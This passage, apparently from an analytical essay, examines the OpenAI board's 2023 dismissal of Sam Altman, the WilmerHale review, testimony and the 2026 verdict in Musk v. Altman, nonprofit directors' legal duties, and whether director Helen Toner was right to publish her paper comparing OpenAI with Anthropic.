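- the directors expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company;
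- they acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond;
- they acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor told reporters the review had also concluded that the old board acted in good faith. He described "a significant breakdown in trust between the prior board, and Sam and Greg" (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*).

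OpenAI mentioned neither Toner nor her paper in the summary. WilmerHale examined governance problems that people had raised with the old board, and an attempt to remove a director is surely one of those, so the lawyers probably looked into it. But OpenAI published no finding on whether Altman had misreported McCauley's opinion or whether the attempt to remove Toner influenced the vote.

The finding about safety makes it unlikely that the directors dismissed Altman because they shared the paper's criticism of how OpenAI released ChatGPT. It does not rule out the attempt to remove Toner as a cause, because the list of excluded concerns covers Altman's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not his statements to directors. A false report to Sutskever could have destroyed trust between the board and Altman.

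WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" shows only that the firm did not think the old board had been obliged to fire him. The firm could still have found that he deliberately lied to the board. Someone who agrees with thezvi about the gravity of such a lie would expect the lawyers to have said that it required dismissal. But boards have wide discretion over whom they employ, and a lawyer could think a chief executive had lied and still conclude that the directors were free to keep him.

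There are also reasons to be cautious about the summary as a whole. The committee that hired WilmerHale released it, and the board then used it to support keeping Altman, who had made his return conditional on a board that would work with him. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. She was close to Musk and a witness for his side, but the full report does remain unpublished. Sutskever, who had recommended Altman's dismissal, had no complaint about the independence of Taylor and Summers, though he said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

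### The exchange in The Economist

In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (May 2024), Toner and McCauley drew on their experience to argue for regulation. They had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's structure might be a model for other developers, but now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." If that is right, the dispute over the paper was a symptom of weak self-governance, and directors who depend on the chief executive for information, and whom he can try to replace, would sooner or later have clashed with him over something.

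Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. They pointed out that the two women had given "ample input" to the review. They also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined.

Taylor and Summers based their view of Altman's character on a later period, when he had every reason to be open with a board that had just confirmed him in his job. His behaviour towards them is weak evidence of what he said to Sutskever in October 2023. They rejected the former directors' claims in general terms and did not explain what Altman had told his colleagues about Toner.

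They also went slightly further than the published findings by writing that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" Altman's replacement. The finding in the summary is that product safety concerns did not motivate the decision. In the podcast interview, Toner complained that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. Her complaint was about honesty, even though the subject was safety, so she and WilmerHale could both be right.

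### Altman's testimony and the verdict

In court on 12 May 2026, Altman accepted that trust had broken down, but not that his dishonesty had caused it. Molo told him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he denied creating a "toxic culture of lying". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he said the dismissal had left him angry and hurt.

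"Breakdown in trust" was also WilmerHale's phrase, and everyone involved can agree to it because it does not assign fault. If Altman gave Sutskever a false account of McCauley's view, that would have contributed to the breakdown whether he lied or misunderstood her. In the press accounts of his testimony, Altman did not claim that Toner had dismissed him over the paper. He had reason to say so if he believed it, though his lawyers may have preferred not to reopen the subject.

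The jury gave its verdict on 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation. Its nine members unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had claimed that Altman and Brockman breached OpenAI's charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. The time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported.

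The verdict therefore did not settle why the board fired Altman. Jurors heard about the firing because a magistrate judge had ruled it relevant, and Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's honesty. But the jury did not have to decide whether he had been honest. Even a finding for Musk on the charitable trust would not have required jurors to say why four directors voted to fire Altman. The verdict neither clears Altman of misleading the board nor supports his explanation that there was a miscommunication.

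### The order of events

The available dates suggest that discussions about dismissing Altman were already under way before the attempt to remove Toner, in which case that attempt cannot have started them. However, the most important date comes from Toner, who was a party to the dispute.

| When | What happened | Who gives the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By November 2022 | Sutskever begins to consider removing Altman | Sutskever, under oath |
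| October 2023 | Two executives complain to directors about Altman | Toner, in the podcast interview |
| By 26 October | CSET publishes the paper | CSET's newsletter |
| Late October | Altman allegedly misleads a director about Toner, while directors are already talking "pretty seriously" about dismissing him | Toner, in the podcast interview |
| Unknown | An independent director, probably D'Angelo, asks Sutskever for screenshots, and Sutskever writes his memo | Sutskever could not remember the date |
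| 17 November | The board dismisses Altman | The board's statement |

If Toner has the dates right, Altman's objection, her apology and the conversations about removing her all happened around the end of October. The directors fired him less than three weeks later. The dispute could have changed a director's mind in that time, even if it did not start the discussion about firing him.

The date of Sutskever's memo would help show how much the dispute contributed. If the independent directors asked for the memo before the paper appeared, they were already preparing a case against Altman, and the attempt to remove Toner only added to it. If they asked afterwards, the attempt may have led them from discussing Altman's removal to planning it. Reuters reported that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence, which suggests that much of the material was older than the paper. In his deposition,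 however, Sutskever said he compiled the memo when the independent directors asked for it.

Sutskever already wanted Altman gone, and Toner says she was seriously considering his removal. So the attempt to remove Toner from the board is more likely to have swayed McCauley or D'Angelo. McCauley would have learned that Altman was using her name against a colleague, a strong reason to distrust him. But she has not said that this decided her vote, and nobody has shown when D'Angelo made up his mind.

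Altman's attempt to remove Toner from the board is easier to defend as a reason for firing him quickly than as a reason for firing him, since one new ally on the board could have given him the votes to keep his job. Waiting a few months to investigate would have been fairer to him but riskier for the directors.

Without the attempt to remove Toner, the four directors would probably still have tried to dismiss Altman, because they had other complaints. But they would have had less reason to do it in mid-November. They might then have questioned Altman, consulted lawyers and prepared an explanation for the staff, or lost their majority to a new director before they were ready.

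## What the law asks of a nonprofit director who speaks in public

The statutes on directors' duties in Delaware and California do not mention public criticism. A court judging Toner's paper would have applied a charity director's general duties of care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission. On the public evidence, she probably broke none of them. Her colleagues could still have removed her lawfully, because they did not need a legal reason.

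### Delaware law, California supervision and OpenAI's bylaws

The OpenAI nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with offices in California. American courts usually judge directors by the law of the state of incorporation, and OpenAI's bylaws also specify Delaware law. But California's attorney general supervises charities that operate in the state, so OpenAI had to register there. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes its certificate of incorporation from December 2015 and its bylaws from January 2016.

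Under those bylaws, the board directs everything the nonprofit does. Each director has one vote, may inspect the books, and must follow any policy OpenAI adopts on conflicts of interest. No clause covers confidentiality, publications or talking to the press. OpenAI may have had a separate policy on these subjects, but nobody has reported that Altman accused Toner of breaking one.

OpenAI had probably amended its 2016 bylaws by October 2023. They limited the board to seven directors, but nine people sat on it at the end of 2022, so at least that clause had presumably changed.

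OpenAI also changed its stated purpose. The purpose in the 2015 certificate was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's appeal against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the newer wording, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Both versions rule out private gain.

### Care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission

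California's *Corporations Code section 5231*, as published by Public.Law, requires directors to act in good faith, in a way they believe serves the corporation's best interests, and with the care and "reasonable inquiry" of an ordinarily prudent person. The legislature wrote it for California's own nonprofit corporations, so it is only a guide to how a court would treat OpenAI's directors, but Delaware's standard is similar.

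Loyalty means putting the corporation's interests ahead of one's own and those of any other organisation. Lawyers often call the remaining duty "obedience". Lorman (2018), a company that trains professionals, defines it as acting within the organisation's purposes and making sure it pursues its mission.

A business's directors ultimately serve its shareholders, but a charity has no owners, so its directors serve its mission. According to Cal State LA's *Duties and Liabilities of Trustees*, the best interests of a nonprofit corporation "are its charitable purposes". Delaware's Supreme Court similarly held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", a passage the Delaware Court of Chancery quoted in *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* (2014).

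Toner therefore owed loyalty to OpenAI's purposes rather than to Altman, and to the commercial company only insofar as it served those purposes.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who had also run a large nonprofit for three years, described the same three duties to jurors in *Musk v. Altman* on 7 May 2026, the Mendocino Voice reported. He said a nonprofit's board oversees the staff and does not manage the organisation itself. One of its most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and it may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

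Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer at $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that they had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000. He described the customary practice of nonprofits, and his opinions about OpenAI assumed that Musk's side would prove its facts. On that assumption, he thought the board could not tolerate a chief executive who gave it unreliable information, or who released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. He said this would be true even if the model turned out to be safe.

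The newspaper's account does not mention Toner's paper or report Schizer saying anything about a director who publishes her own judgement. His testimony supports her right to judge Altman's work, but he discussed doing so through oversight and dismissal, which directors carry out together.

### Whether the paper revealed anything confidential

A director's duty of loyalty includes confidentiality, even where the bylaws do not mention it. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Duty of Loyalty* lists trade secrets, donor lists, personal records and lawyers' advice among the information a director must protect, and adds that board discussions should often stay confidential too.

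The comparison does not appear to contain any of these, since it rests on public material. Even its explanation of why OpenAI tested ChatGPT less thoroughly than GPT-4 is a guess an outsider could have made.

A Delaware case about a dissenting director shows what a real breach of the duty of loyalty might look like. Simon Michael sat on the board of Shocking Technologies, a company that was running out of money. He wanted another board seat for a group of investors and hoped to reduce the chief executive's hold over the board. According to *Delaware Court Finds Dissident Director Breached Duty of Loyalty* (Haas, 2012), Michael discouraged the only likely investor from putting in more money and revealed that the company had no alternative, so that the investor could demand better terms.

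Noble (2012), in *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael*, ruled that Michael had breached his duty of loyalty. The two directors' conduct differs in almost every respect that mattered to the judge:

| | Simon Michael | Helen Toner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the director disclosed | The company's lack of cash and of other investors | Public facts and her opinion of them |
| Who received it | The investor the company was relying on | Officials and researchers who read CSET's work |
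| What the director wanted | A board seat for allies and a weaker chief executive | To help outsiders judge promises about AI |
| Harm the director could foresee | The company's collapse | Embarrassment, and perhaps harder questions from a regulator |

Toner could not have relied on good intentions alone. Michael said he was trying to improve the company's governance, but Noble held that a director who takes steps that will foreseeably cause significant harm is disloyal even if he believes they will help in the long run. Toner's better defence is that the foreseeable harm was small.

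Noble also wrote that a majority "may not muzzle a minority board member" just because it dislikes what she is saying, and that a dissenter has considerable freedom to share her concerns with shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders. Toner could have argued that the public was the nearest equivalent, since the nonprofit's mission is to benefit humanity, but the public, unlike shareholders, cannot vote directors out.

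Delaware Litigation's *No Damages Proven for Breach of Fiduciary Duty by Director* (2012) notes that the court vacated this decision in May 2015, so it no longer has legal force and only shows how one judge reasoned. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains A Director's Duty Of Loyalty* adds that the information Michael leaked was not about wrongdoing. The ruling therefore left open whether a director may disclose confidential evidence of misconduct, but Toner's paper disclosed no such evidence.

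### Whether Toner or CSET gained from it

Georgetown paid Toner to write papers, and CSET gained another publication. These are ordinary benefits of a job that OpenAI mentioned when it announced her appointment to its board. Nobody has reported that Anthropic paid her or CSET for the comparison, or that she held a stake in Anthropic.

The formal rules on conflicts of interest did not apply to Toner's paper because it was not a transaction with OpenAI. Section 144 of the Delaware Code and the matching article of OpenAI's bylaws cover contracts and other transactions between a corporation and its directors, or other organisations in which they have a role.

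Toner's link to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy is too indirect to count for much. Open Philanthropy was her former employer and funded CSET, and one of its co-founders was married to a founder of Anthropic. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the court limited its scrutiny to financial harm to the charity or its beneficiaries and to personal benefit for the director or his family. This link does not make praise for Anthropic a benefit of that kind.

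A better argument is that Toner had divided loyalties, because she worked for CSET while owing loyalty to OpenAI. Haas notes that directors with two roles sometimes need to stay out of one side's deliberations. Toner could similarly have left the case study on companies to Imbrie and Daniels. But the cases Haas discusses involve directors with ties to investors who stood to make money, and I know of no rule that requires the same of a director with only a professional interest in a subject.

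### Whether she was careless

The duty of care mostly concerns how directors make decisions for the corporation, such as whether they read the documents and ask questions. Toner did not write the paper as part of her board work, so the duty barely applies to it. The paper's treatment of Anthropic's motives is open to criticism as scholarship, but making an unsupported inference in a policy paper falls far short of neglecting a director's duties.

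A prudent director might have told the board about the paper before it came out. Nobody has reported that Toner did, and Altman's reaction suggests that the comparison surprised him. Even under California's standard, it would be hard to base a legal claim on not telling the board, because a director who acts in good faith and with reasonable care is not liable for the result. Section 5231 protects such a director even for acts that "exceed or defeat" the charity's purpose.

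### Whether the mission forbids, allows or requires criticism

Suppose a director's published criticism costs her company $50 million in lost contracts but leads the whole industry to test its models for longer. A director of an ordinary software company would have to show that the company could expect to earn the money back. A director of the OpenAI nonprofit could count the extra testing itself as a gain, because safer AI development is part of the charity's purpose.

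According to Not For Private Gain, the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm also required it, before the 2025 restructuring, to put the charitable mission above all else. The Charter allows for conflict between OpenAI's commercial success and its mission. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first.

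Altman could have used the mission against Toner too. If he believed that humanity's best chance was for OpenAI to build AGI first, then anything that weakened OpenAI with regulators, customers or recruits also weakened the mission. Under *Oberly*, directors have no power to do anything that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals or jeopardises its assets. The nonprofit's main asset was its control of a company that the criticism might damage, but a few sentences in a policy paper fall well short of either standard.

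The duty to the mission allowed Toner's criticism. Courts do not second-guess reasonable decisions by a charity's directors, but they defer mainly to the board as a whole. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code, the board manages a corporation, and a single director cannot set its policy. If a majority had required directors to clear anything they wrote about AI companies with the board, Toner would have had a much weaker case for publishing without permission.

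The mission would rarely have required Toner to publish. A director who thinks a charity is harming its beneficiaries must do something about it, but she usually has better means than publishing. California's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* advises new directors who suspect that someone has misused the charity's money to write a report, take it to the board and have their concerns recorded in the minutes. Anyone who suspects financial abuse can also report it to the attorney general. By analogy, Toner's duty to speak about ChatGPT's effects was strongest in the boardroom. Publishing could become a duty only if both the board and the officials who supervise charities had refused to act, and nothing like that had happened by October 2023.

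### Reprimand, and the case of David Wilson

The mildest response to a director's speech is to criticise her. Altman, like anyone else, was free to tell Toner that she had done harm. The board could also have passed a resolution criticising her, but it would have had no legal effect on her seat or vote.

The US Supreme Court considered such a resolution in *Houston Community College System v. Wilson*. Voters elected David Wilson to the college system's board in 2013, and he soon began to attack his colleagues in public. He complained about a "pay to play" culture and a $45 million deal to set up a college in Qatar (Howe, *College board's censure of one of its members didn't violate First Amendment*, 2022). He also sued the college and fellow trustees, paid for automated phone calls against some of them, and hired a private investigator to find out whether one lived in the district she represented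 (Associated Press, *Justices reject Texas college official's claims over censure*, 2022).

The board censured Wilson in 2018. He argued that the censure punished him for speaking and so violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government. A federal appeals court agreed with him, but in March 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a purely verbal censure gave Wilson no claim, largely because his colleagues had a right to speak as well. The board had also barred Wilson from its offices and from claiming travel expenses. The Free Speech Center's *Houston Community College System v. Wilson* notes that the justices did not decide whether the board could do that, because they did not think he had properly raised the question.

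The ruling is relevant to OpenAI in one respect. If an elected official must accept his colleagues' formal disapproval, a director of a private charity has little ground to object when her colleagues formally disapprove of her.

The rest of the case does not apply to Toner, because the First Amendment restrains governments and OpenAI's board was private. Wilson could ask a court whether his board had gone too far by taking away his expenses, but Toner would have had no constitutional claim even if OpenAI had removed her from the board for a single sentence. Their roles also differed. Troutman Pepper's *Supreme Court Finds Censure of Community College Trustee Did Not Violate* (2022) explains that each of the nine Houston trustees represents a district for six years, so Wilson answered to voters who had elected him to speak for them. Toner, by contrast, owed her seat to her fellow directors.

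### Resignation and removal

Colleagues may ask a director to resign, and she may refuse. An OpenAI lawyer pressed Toner to resign, but over Altman's dismissal rather than the paper. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports Toner's account that the lawyer told her the company might collapse and that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned immediately. She called this an intimidation tactic and replied that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission".

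Toner's answer is right in principle, since the nonprofit did not exist to keep the company alive. But directors also have to protect a charity's assets, and a board that destroyed nearly all of them would need a very good explanation. The lawyer's claim was also doubtful, because resigning afterward would not have undone the vote.

If a director won't resign, the others can vote her out. Under the 2016 bylaws, the directors were also the nonprofit's "members", and the members could remove any director "with or without cause". They needed no meeting or notice, only the signatures of enough members, which by the earlier count meant four of six. They could also have declined to re-elect her, since the bylaws called for annual elections. The certificate of incorporation stated that OpenAI had no members, but in either case only the directors could have voted. *Non-profit motives*, an article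 from November 2023, also describes a majority of directors as able to remove a colleague.

*Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* shows how little protection an outvoted director has. Bishop Macram Max Gassis chaired a Delaware charity that sent aid to Sudan and was its public face. In August 2013 his fellow directors voted to remove him after a long quarrel over money and personalities. He claimed that they were retaliating against him for asking to see the charity's records. The court found that they were not, and that the bylaws let them remove him without cause in any case. It also held that a charity's directors owe their duties to its beneficiaries and not to one another. The decision was upheld on appeal.

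The bishop lost partly because his opponents already had a majority, so the judge saw no logic in the accusation that they had removed him to entrench themselves. Altman did not have a majority in October 2023, and removing Toner might have given him one, along with more security in his job. If he had succeeded, a court could have asked whether he had acted for his own benefit and whether he had won votes by misreporting what McCauley thought. But it would have done so on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries, and Toner's own wish to keep her seat would not have mattered.

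### A lawsuit

OpenAI could have sued Toner for breach of duty, but it would have gained almost nothing by winning. Shocking Technologies proved its case against Michael and recovered no damages, because the investor he had tried to discourage paid $3 million anyway and the company raised another $10 million within months. OpenAI would have had at least as much trouble showing what Toner's paper had cost it. Noble also refused to make Michael pay the company's legal fees. Delaware Litigation reports that he feared a majority could use such orders as a "hammer" to silence dissenters.

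California lets more people sue over a charity's affairs, including the charity's directors and officers and the attorney general. Guerrero (2023) explained this for the state's Supreme Court in *Turner v. Victoria*, two months before Toner's paper came out. A court may also remove a director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty. These laws cover nonprofits incorporated in California, so Altman might not have been able to use them against a director of a Delaware nonprofit.

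The Turner case also shows that California protects a director's dissent when it takes the form of a lawsuit. Debra Turner sued her fellow directors over a $15 million settlement, and at the next election none of them nominated her for another term. The court let her continue the lawsuit, since directors could otherwise end any case against them by removing the person who had brought it. It did not give her back her seat. A director who publishes an article has no comparable protection, because there is no lawsuit to preserve.

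The California attorney general is mainly concerned with a charity's assets and who controls it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with the office, *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), which includes terms on share classes and the election of the new company's directors.

### What academic freedom protects

Toner defended the paper as academic work, which might suggest that academic freedom protected it. The best-known American statement of that principle is a 1940 agreement between the American Association of University Professors and an association of colleges. Under the agreement, teachers should have full freedom to do research and publish the results, and their institutions should not censor or discipline them when they speak as citizens. Teachers should also make clear that they are not speaking for the institution.

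Academic freedom is a promise that universities make to their scholars. At a private university such as Georgetown, it has legal force mainly through contracts and the university's own rules. Those rules also determine how far it covers a research centre's staff, as opposed to professors. If Altman had asked Georgetown to withdraw the paper or punish Toner, academic freedom would have been a good reason to refuse.

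OpenAI had not promised Toner academic freedom. Academic freedom protects a scholar's post at her university, but it does not entitle her to keep a seat on another organization's board. It also would not have excused Toner for publishing the board's secrets, because she separately took on a duty of confidentiality when she became a director. OpenAI and Toner could have agreed in advance on what she might write about the company, but nobody has reported that OpenAI asked for any limits when it appointed her in 2021.

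## Arguments for and against publishing the comparison

Even if Toner could lawfully publish the comparison, she may have been wrong to do so. By custom, directors argue with management in private, though no court would enforce this. Altman thought she had broken that custom, and so did at least two people who wanted or defended his dismissal.

### What a director's criticism costs

Readers assume that a director knows more than she publishes, so they could mistake even a guess about OpenAI's reasons for inside knowledge. Careful wording would not have prevented this, because readers cannot tell what a director has left out.

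Toner testified, as Robertson and colleagues reported, that when ChatGPT came out she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", and that this made her think Altman did not want to help the directors oversee him. CSET's director told Axios that Altman had been reassuring governments that his board could fire him. But a board that learned about ChatGPT from Twitter was a weaker check than officials would have supposed. Toner could not properly publish this while she was a director, so she assessed OpenAI's signals while leaving out one of the most important things she knew about them.

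Toner also had better ways to influence OpenAI than most of its critics. She could question Altman, ask for documents, propose a resolution and vote to dismiss him. Many board members think a director accepts a limit on her public speech in exchange for these powers. OpenAI's directors did complain privately that they weren't told about ChatGPT's launch, and Zilis testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about this. But there is no report that Toner raised the launch's effect on competitors with the board before she wrote about it.

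However, a private complaint would not have served the paper's purpose, which was to help officials interpret what AI companies do. Officials would have learned nothing from a discussion in OpenAI's boardroom. Private criticism would have suited Toner as a director who wanted the company to change, but it was of little use to her as a researcher writing for people in government.

The praise for Anthropic was probably more harmful than the criticism of OpenAI. A director who says her company should be more careful may be trying to improve it, but if she holds up a competitor as the better example, she also points customers and recruits to an alternative. In autumn 2023, a safety researcher with offers from both companies could have read that an OpenAI director admired Anthropic's restraint. No one has identified a recruit or customer OpenAI lost this way, and its Charter called for directors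 to help a safety-conscious competitor in some circumstances. Still, OpenAI's staff could reasonably have expected its directors not to promote a competitor.

Trust among the directors suffered too. People speak less freely in a meeting if they expect to read a colleague's verdict on their work afterwards, and this board was already deadlocked over new members. In Toner's favour, she doesn't seem to have repeated anything a colleague had told her in confidence. Altman's alleged response did more damage to trust. In the deposition extracts that Heath published, a lawyer asked McCauley whether each of six incidents, none of them the paper, had contributed to Altman's dismissal. She agreed that one that had was his misrepresentation of her as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board.

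### Sutskever's and Skeet's judgements

Sutskever's opinion is notable because he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked whether the article was appropriate for a director, he said under oath that he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate".

He gave no real reason, but the praise for Anthropic was the only part of the article he remembered two years later, which suggests it was what bothered him. He also testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that the company was probably paying his lawyers. This is a reason for some caution, but he was hardly shielding Altman, since he confirmed in the same deposition that he had accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying".

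Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at Santa Clara University, argued in *OpenAI’s Board Might Have Been Dysfunctional–but They Made the Right Choice* (2023) that writing papers about a company while sitting on its board can be a conflict of interest that violates the duty of loyalty. If Toner felt strongly about the paper, Skeet wrote, "that was the moment to resign". Skeet nonetheless thought the board was right to fire Altman.

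Skeet's objection applies to any paper about the company, favorable or critical. Taken literally, it would have prevented Toner from writing that researchers had welcomed the GPT-4 system card. A board could adopt a rule against such papers, but OpenAI would have needed to tell Toner about it when it appointed her, because she studied AI policy for a living.

### The alleged connection to Anthropic

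Before asking Sutskever about the paper, Eddy asked him about Toner's old job at Open Philanthropy, then about its co-founder Holden Karnofsky and his marriage to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei. She did not state a conclusion, but the order of her questions suggested that these ties might explain Toner's praise of Anthropic.

Each link is real. Sutskever confirmed the family relationships, though he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's time at Open Philanthropy. She left that job before Anthropic existed, and she did not hide it. While she was an OpenAI director, DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published a biography of her that lists both the job and her board seat.

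Toner's connection to Anthropic through Karnofsky does not show that she had anything to gain. Karnofsky had an interest in Anthropic's reputation through his wife, so he would have had a conflict of interest if he had written the paper. His marriage would be relevant to Toner only if he influenced the paper or she wrote the passage to please him, and Eddy's questions established neither.

A more plausible worry is that Toner shared Anthropic's outlook. She had spent years among people who feared a race to build powerful AI, and she may have found the company's explanation of its delay easy to believe. That could be why she and her co-authors asserted that the company's motive was good without arguing for it. Such a bias is a fault in the research, different from having a stake in the company, and readers can correct for it by checking the argument.

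Toner testified that by April 2023 OpenAI's directors had agreed that a director's conflict of interest was excessive if the director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models in competition with OpenAI. Her job at CSET involved nothing of the kind. But this account of the standard is her own, and the standard concerns involvement with companies, so a director could meet it and still publish something unwise.

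Altman seems to have applied a stricter standard. Toner testified that in April 2023 he emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that it seemed D'Angelo needed to step down. Quora offered competitors' models through Poe but trained none itself. Brockman then gave another reason, saying that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was causing confusion inside OpenAI. Toner suspected that the two men wanted an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active overseer. If her account is right, Altman had cited ties to competitors in trying to remove an independent director six months before he objected to her paper.

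Eddy also asked about the proposal, made after Altman's dismissal, to merge with Anthropic, and Sutskever recalled Toner as its strongest supporter. Toner denies this. In a public reply reproduced in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she had not brought about the board's call with Anthropic, and she disputed that the other directors had supported a merger. Whoever is right, the proposal is poor evidence of why she had praised Anthropic, because it came weeks after the paper.

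### The case for publishing

OpenAI had appointed Toner for her "deep expertise in AI policy and global AI strategy research", according to its announcement, which the database LittleSis reproduces. She had to keep doing research to maintain that expertise, and by 2023 nobody could write usefully for officials about language models without discussing OpenAI.

OpenAI could answer that it wanted Toner's expertise in its boardroom. A law professor on a bank's board would not normally publish an article rating the bank against its competitors, and few people would think this restricted the professor's scholarship much. But the professor could still write about banking without discussing that bank, while a study of how AI companies signal their intentions would look odd without the company that made ChatGPT.

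The bank's board also answers to shareholders, whereas OpenAI's board had a mission to benefit humanity. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, both OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusually wide discretion, consistent with a view of governance in which directors consider consumers and employees as well as investors. Toner could argue that the public had a claim to hear about a race that affected it. Her colleagues could reply that OpenAI had given this discretion to the six directors as a group, to weigh the public interest together, and not to each director to take her own view to the public.

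Some readers defended Toner by separating her two jobs. ConstableJelly (2023), a commenter on a technology forum, pointed out that she had written the paper for CSET, not as an OpenAI director, and that she and her co-authors had not told OpenAI to copy Anthropic. This describes the paper fairly, but few readers separate a person's jobs so clearly, and Altman's email shows that he did not.

Toner also drew the comparison from public facts. In December 2023 Altman told an interviewer, "We definitely accelerated the race". It is hard to call the criticism of ChatGPT's launch disloyal when he conceded much of it within two months, although a chief executive may admit things that he would not want a director to announce. Relying on public information also weakens the case for Toner's involvement, because Imbrie and Daniels could have written the passage without her.

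The best argument for letting directors criticise their companies is that their silence or praise is otherwise worthless as evidence. Suppose ten AI companies each have a policy researcher on the board, and six of the companies are careful. If custom forbids directors to publish criticism, an official who sees none still knows only that six companies in ten are careful. If directors may publish criticism, and those at three of the four careless companies do, then six of the seven companies without public criticism are careful. The official therefore learns something even about the seven companies whose directors have published nothing.

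This mattered to OpenAI in particular, because Altman had cited the board's power over him as a reason to trust the company. Officials had no way to tell whether the directors ever disagreed with him. Boards rarely dismiss a chief executive and usually keep their other disagreements private, so before 17 November a published disagreement was one of the few signs of independence an outsider could have seen. Toner's critics can say that directors prove their independence by voting, as the four who dismissed Altman did. A published disagreement would also have shown only that Toner was independent, not that the board was.

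### What else Toner could have done

Toner had at least five alternatives to publishing as she did:

| Alternative | Benefit | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the board first | Altman would have heard about the comparison from her and could have answered it | An awkward conversation, and probably pressure to change the text |
| Disclosing her seat prominently | Officials could have allowed for bias and inside knowledge | More attention to the fact that the critic was a director |
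| Leaving the passage to Imbrie and Daniels | Some distance between OpenAI's director and the judgement | The passage would have lost her expertise, and her name would still have been on the paper |
| Cutting the comparison | Probably no quarrel | A weaker case study, and some risk to CSET's credibility |
| Resigning first | Freedom to criticise OpenAI, though not to reveal its secrets | Her seat, her vote and the balance of the board |

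Toner could easily have told the board about the paper before publication, and she had asked for similar consideration on D'Angelo's behalf. When Altman suggested in April 2023 that D'Angelo should leave, she urged him to discuss the problem with D'Angelo before going any further. Her colleagues could fairly have expected a warning from her six months later. If they had demanded changes, she would have had to refuse, because CSET could not let a company edit research about itself. The quarrel might then have started earlier, but Altman could not have complained that she had surprised him.

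A sentence at the start of the case study disclosing Toner's seat on OpenAI's board would have helped officials more than OpenAI. Altman feared the weight of a director's criticism, and the disclosure would have added to it. But officials needed to know about her seat, even if OpenAI would have preferred that they not notice it.

If Toner had left the passage to her co-authors, the paper would have needed a note saying so, because readers assume that authors agree with everything published under their names. Some would still have doubted that she had stayed out of it, since all three were writing the paper for the same centre.

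Cutting the comparison would also have raised doubts about CSET, whose director told Axios that it offers policymakers "unbiased, nonpartisan" information. If the centre had left OpenAI, the best-known AI company, out of a study of AI companies because a colleague sat on OpenAI's board, officials would have had reason to wonder what else it left out. Toner could instead have kept the comparison and made it fairer. Removing the claim about Anthropic's motive and mentioning that OpenAI had held back GPT-4 for half a year would have made the contrast less striking but harder to attack.

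Resigning, as Skeet recommended, would have been out of proportion to a few sentences in a policy paper. It would also have given Altman the vacancy he soon tried to create.

Toner should have told the board about the paper before publication and made sure that CSET prominently disclosed her board seat. These steps would have taken little effort and addressed the most reasonable complaints about her conduct, but they would not have satisfied Altman, who thought any criticism from a director was harmful.

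### What a policy on directors' speech could settle

Large listed companies often have governance guidelines under which management speaks for the company and directors refer journalists to management. These guidelines stop a director from appearing to announce company policy, but they are less useful when she writes about the company under her own name for another employer, as Toner did. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws did not cover public statements by directors, and the closest thing to a later rule that has become public is the test for conflicts of interest.

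A board like OpenAI's could require directors to get their colleagues' approval before publishing, or only to give them notice. Requiring approval would let the majority silence the directors most likely to disagree with it. Under that rule, Toner would have needed four of six votes in October 2023. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had opposed her, she would have had at most three, and the passage would not have appeared.

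A notice rule would have required Toner to send her colleagues the passage in advance, perhaps two weeks before publication. They could have corrected mistakes, pointed out anything confidential and prepared a reply, but the final decision on what to publish would have been hers. The rule would have protected OpenAI from surprises but not from criticism, which a board that wants independent directors has to accept to some degree.

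### Paul Christiano's statement in 2026

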